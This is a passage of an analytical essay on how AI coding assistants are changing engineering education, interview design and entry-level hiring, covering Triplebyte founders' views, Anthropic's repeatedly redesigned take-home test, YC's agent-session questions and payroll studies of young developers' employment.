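There is also evidence against him. In three field experiments at large firms, which Yao summarizes, an AI coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks most for less experienced developers. The findings may be compatible, because a count of completed tasks leaves out the time senior colleagues spend checking them. Experienced engineers may still gain the most useful output even if beginners gain the most output overall, but nobody has measured both in the same study.

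French-Owen said that if he were back in college, he would study systems, including how databases, queues, the web's HTTP protocol and the version-control tool Git work. He would also spend a semester building something new every week and pushing the models as far as they would go. In July 2025, the Lightcone hosts gave students advice that was less about computer science. They recommended building side projects and developing agency, the ability to find a problem and act on it without instructions (Y Combinator, 2025). They also recommended working inside an industry to learn what it needs, as Flexport's founder did by becoming a leading importer of medical hot tubs. This is good advice for the future founders YC is looking for, but it is less complete for someone who wants to be the kind of systems engineer Taggar describes.

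The hosts criticized computer science courses that ban tools like Cursor. They have a point, since graduates will use such tools at work, but the learning experiments give teachers a reason to keep some work free of AI. A 2026 MIT committee, which Yao cites, suggested letting students use AI without restriction on assignments in courses where the main assessment forbids it.

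## How to test and hire engineers who use AI

In the March 2025 episode of Lightcone, Friedman asked Taggar what he would have engineers do if he were starting Triplebyte again. Taggar's main lesson from the company was that employers want different things, so they should decide what a job needs before they design a test for it. Stripe and Gusto, for example, had no reason to test computer science theory. Today, he said, he would at least measure how well candidates use AI tools. He might also test how quickly they can build a product, expecting much more than before, since ChatGPT could answer many of Triplebyte's old questions perfectly.

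He admitted that this contradicted his earlier suggestion that fast coding may be an outdated mark of a great engineer. The two ideas are compatible if they refer to different kinds of speed. Writing correct code quickly matters little when a model does it in seconds, but how quickly a vague request becomes a working product still depends on how well the engineer divides up the task, gives clear instructions and notices the model's mistakes. An employer can only measure these skills if the test leaves some of that work to the engineer.

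### Tic-tac-toe under three conditions

One of Triplebyte's classic questions was to build tic-tac-toe. Taggar said that unsupervised candidates will do this in about two seconds, and the employer will learn almost nothing. If an interviewer watches them and bans AI, the old question still works, but the interviewer is testing them without the tools they will use in the job. Friedman raised the third option of allowing AI and writing new questions, because the old ones have become trivial. One of the hosts guessed that the new questions would have to be a hundred times harder. Taggar said that everyone hiring engineers should be trying to work out which option to choose, and that he wasn't sure himself.

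His principle suggests that whether to ban AI in a hiring test depends on the job. A test without AI shows what candidates understand on their own, which matters if they will have to catch a model's mistakes. Allowing AI makes the test closer to daily work, but a good enough model can hide the differences between candidates.

Hu proposed watching whether candidates notice when a model's solution looks reasonable but is bad. Taggar compared this to an interview where candidates review code instead of writing it. Hu would also test system design and see how good a product the candidate can produce.

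An advantage of her idea is that the interviewer needs only code with a fault that is hard to see, rather than a problem that AI can't solve. As models improve, interviewers may have to plant the faults themselves. They would also have to supervise the interview, because a candidate working alone could ask a second model to review the code.

### Why an easy test stops working

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are strong. If 90% of the strong applicants and 10% of the weak ones pass a test, 18 strong and 8 weak applicants pass, so 69% of those who pass are strong. If AI raises the weak applicants' pass rate to 90%, 72 of them pass along with the same 18 strong ones, and only 20% of those who pass are strong. That is the same share as among all the applicants, so the test no longer helps the employer identify the strong ones. The employer also has 90 people to interview instead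 of 26.

Even if only half of the weak applicants use AI, 40 weak applicants pass in total, and the share of strong people among those who pass drops to 31%.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone who passes is strong are the odds before the test multiplied by the strong applicants' pass rate divided by the weak applicants' pass rate. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Pass rates of 90% and 10% have a ratio of 9, which makes the odds 9 to 4, or 69%. Harder questions only help if they raise this ratio. If the model can still answer them alone, strong and weak applicants pass at the same rate and the ratio stays at 1. If half of the strong applicants and 5% of the weak ones pass a harder test, the ratio rises to 10 and 71% of those who pass are strong, but the employer turns away 10 of the 20 strong applicants.

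### AI as the interviewer

In May 2025, Taggar argued that AI could evaluate engineers itself, as he thought it had at Mercor from the start. His company Triplebyte had been a three-sided marketplace, with paid interviewers as the third side. A model that can assess code removes the need for those interviewers and for years of labelling. He also respected Mercor's founders for entering a market where investors had already lost a lot of money on companies like Triplebyte.

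Hu gave the example of Apriora, whose AI agents do screening interviews. Her engineers at Niantic hated doing these interviews, which took a lot of time and very few candidates passed. One of the hosts added that older screening products could only weed out very junior people and non-engineers, but a company might now give an AI interview to senior applicants too.

Hu's evidence for Apriora was that large companies were using it and that it was taking off. This suggests that it saves engineers' time, but not that it picks the right people. To test whether it does, an employer would have to compare candidates' interview grades with how well they later did the job. Ideally it would also hire a few people with low grades, because otherwise it couldn't tell how many good engineers the interview rejects. Neither Taggar nor Hu mentioned such a comparison when they recommended the two companies.

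The Pragmatic Engineer's *Tech hiring* reports that recruiters described candidates' use of teleprompters and AI assistants in interviews as rampant. If a candidate reads out another model's answers, an AI interviewer's grade reflects that model's ability rather than the candidate's. A flaw in a widely used AI interviewer could also affect candidates at every company that uses it, whereas a human interviewer with poor judgment misjudges only the people they meet.

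### What employers changed

Tan guessed in March 2025 that most companies had not caught up and were still giving whiteboard interviews. Some still do, such as the YC startup Bild AI, which lists both a whiteboard interview and a paid work trial in a job posting.

By September 2025, interviewers were reporting harder questions, more worry about cheating and more interviews that allowed AI, according to Orosz (2025), who drew on 63 engineers from large technology companies and startups. So employers were trying several answers to Taggar's question at once. The Pragmatic Engineer interviewed one hiring manager who was still setting problems that a candidate could comfortably solve in about 30 minutes, and concluded that AI assistants had left such challenges with "almost zero signal".

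In *Thoughts on tech interviews in 2026*, avidas, a software engineer who changed jobs in late 2025, saw momentum building for a return to in-person interviews because companies feared cheating. But all but one of avidas's final rounds were still remote, and a couple of companies allowed AI to see how candidates used it. Meta introduced an interview that allows AI in late 2025, in which candidates work on code spread over several files, according to Tessl's *Hiring in the AI Era*. The design company Canva insists that candidates use AI.

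Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* explains why the company rebuilt its interviews. Two years earlier, it mainly wanted to know whether candidates understood the code. It still checks this, but its engineers now spend most of the day directing teams of agents, so it also wants to see whether candidates can do that.

Karat, which bought Triplebyte's test in 2023, now argues that code tests and take-home projects no longer work because the employer sees only the finished code. Karat has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells interviews conducted by people, but the arithmetic above leads to the same conclusion for any unsupervised test that a model can pass.

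### A test that Claude kept passing

Anthropic tried to keep a take-home test useful while allowing AI. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), by Hume, a lead on the company's performance team, describes giving candidates four hours to make a program run faster on a simulated chip. The score was the number of clock cycles the program took, so nobody had to judge the code by eye.

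About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half, and Hume considers it predictive. An early candidate who scored far above everyone else soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's best performers came straight from undergraduate degrees. Triplebyte existed to find hires like these, though these are anecdotes about people who passed.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better to hand the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume found where that model began to struggle, made that the new starting point and cut the time limit to two hours. This worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour. Within two hours, it matched the best result by a human, who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

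Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude is far ahead, so their best strategy might be to watch it work. This is a serious difficulty for Taggar's idea of testing speed with a higher bar, because in a short test most of the speed comes from the model, and candidates may not understand the problem in time to improve on its work.

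Hume next tried a harder problem from real work. Claude solved that too when it had longer to think, probably because many engineers had struggled with similar problems and the training data covered them. Hume finally succeeded with puzzles that were inspired by Zachtronics games and used a tiny, peculiar programming language. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work.

Hume was sad to give up a test that resembled the job. Much of the team's work is now debugging, designing systems and checking that they are correct, which is hard to test objectively in a short time. These are close to the skills Hu wanted to test, so her proposal may focus on the right skills and still be hard to score fairly. Hume also wondered how long the puzzles would last, and Anthropic's models have improved a lot since.

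### Asking for the agent session

Y Combinator has started to look at how applicants work with AI as well as what they build. Its Summer 2026 application included an experimental question asking founders to attach their most impressive coding agent session, according to *Closing the Loop* by vmysla, an applicant.

YC also offers Paxel, a tool that analyses a person's coding sessions and describes how they make decisions. It runs on the user's own computer and sends excerpts to Claude or GPT for scoring. YC receives the scores, written summaries and some redacted decisions. People applying to Startup School Taipei, a YC event, can attach their results to their applications. Taggar proposed something similar in 2025, using a model to measure how well people use AI tools, although YC is choosing founders and event guests instead of employees.

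A session shows things that finished code doesn't, such as whether the applicant noticed a mistake or accepted it. But applicants choose which session to send, and they were all working on different tasks, so the results are hard to compare. A startup in Y Combinator's portfolio sells employers a version that avoids this problem by sending candidates a task, recording how they work on it with agents and grading the session against criteria the employer can change. The adjustable criteria fit Taggar's advice to decide first what the job needs. The company also quotes a YC founder who takes knowledge of the latest agent techniques as a sign of passion, but employers who screen for that knowledge may end up hiring people who read a lot of AI news.

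### Who is getting hired

Better tests don't help people who never get an interview, and employers have been hiring fewer young workers in jobs that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of US workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

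The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them.

Software developers are in the most exposed group. By July 2025, employment of the youngest developers was 20% below its late-2022 peak, according to ADP Research, whose parent company supplies the payroll data. An October 2026 update to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still reports large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older developers. The headline of Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (October 2026) also gives a 20% fall, but this may be the July 2025 figure repeated.

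It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Without controls, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the education control may remove some of AI's effect, because AI may be best at replacing knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also says that with the fullest controls the declines only become statistically significant in 2024, so other causes probably explain the earlier ones.

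The wider market for engineers has stalled. Openings at technology companies worldwide grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and 2.5% in the past year, according to *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026). US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Tech Times UK, however, reports that US software listings are up 15%, led by senior and AI-related jobs.

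Listings may be a poor guide to hiring, however. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44% while hiring has fallen by 17%. Rachitsky thinks this means great engineers are getting harder to find. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention another possibility, that AI leads employers to post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. Openings for product managers, who decide what a company should build, have grown faster than those for engineers since the start of 2023. This fits Taggar's view that product judgment is becoming more valuable, but employers are advertising separate jobs for it as well as expecting it of engineers.

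Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that companies exaggerate AI's part in layoffs. Block blamed AI when it cut 4,000 jobs, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was short of money. Snap also blamed AI for layoffs while an activist investor was demanding cost cuts. New York State now asks companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first full year said yes, and by late May 2026 only Nespresso had. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies fill in the forms themselves.

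Like the Stanford team, they expect any effect to appear as slower hiring, because firing employees is expensive and the company loses their knowledge of it. They cite a Federal Reserve study that found employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave about 8% fewer jobs than otherwise.

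Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for engineers to stay strong because AI speeds up writing code much more than deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. They also expect people to want more software if it gets cheaper. This is a reasonable argument about the total number of jobs, but it isn't very reassuring for juniors, who often write code that somebody else has specified. Narayanan and Kapoor say that individual careers may be rocky even if overall demand is healthy.

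Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, has stopped hiring juniors at her new startup, Wabi. In Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*, she says that a junior takes up the time of an engineer whom AI has made enormously productive, and that a startup can't spare that time. Her argument requires only that a senior engineer's time has become more valuable, not that AI can do the junior's job well. It fits the evidence that agent-written code needs much more review when it comes from less experienced people. But Wabi sells a tool for making apps without engineers, so she has a stake in the idea. She was also the first guest in Platformer's series on AI and jobs to predict fewer engineers.

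Kuyda wants a team of only 10 to 15 people, chosen for agency, product intuition and taste. For each hire, she asks whether the next GPT model will replace them. She went through about 120 candidates to find one iOS engineer who met her standard.
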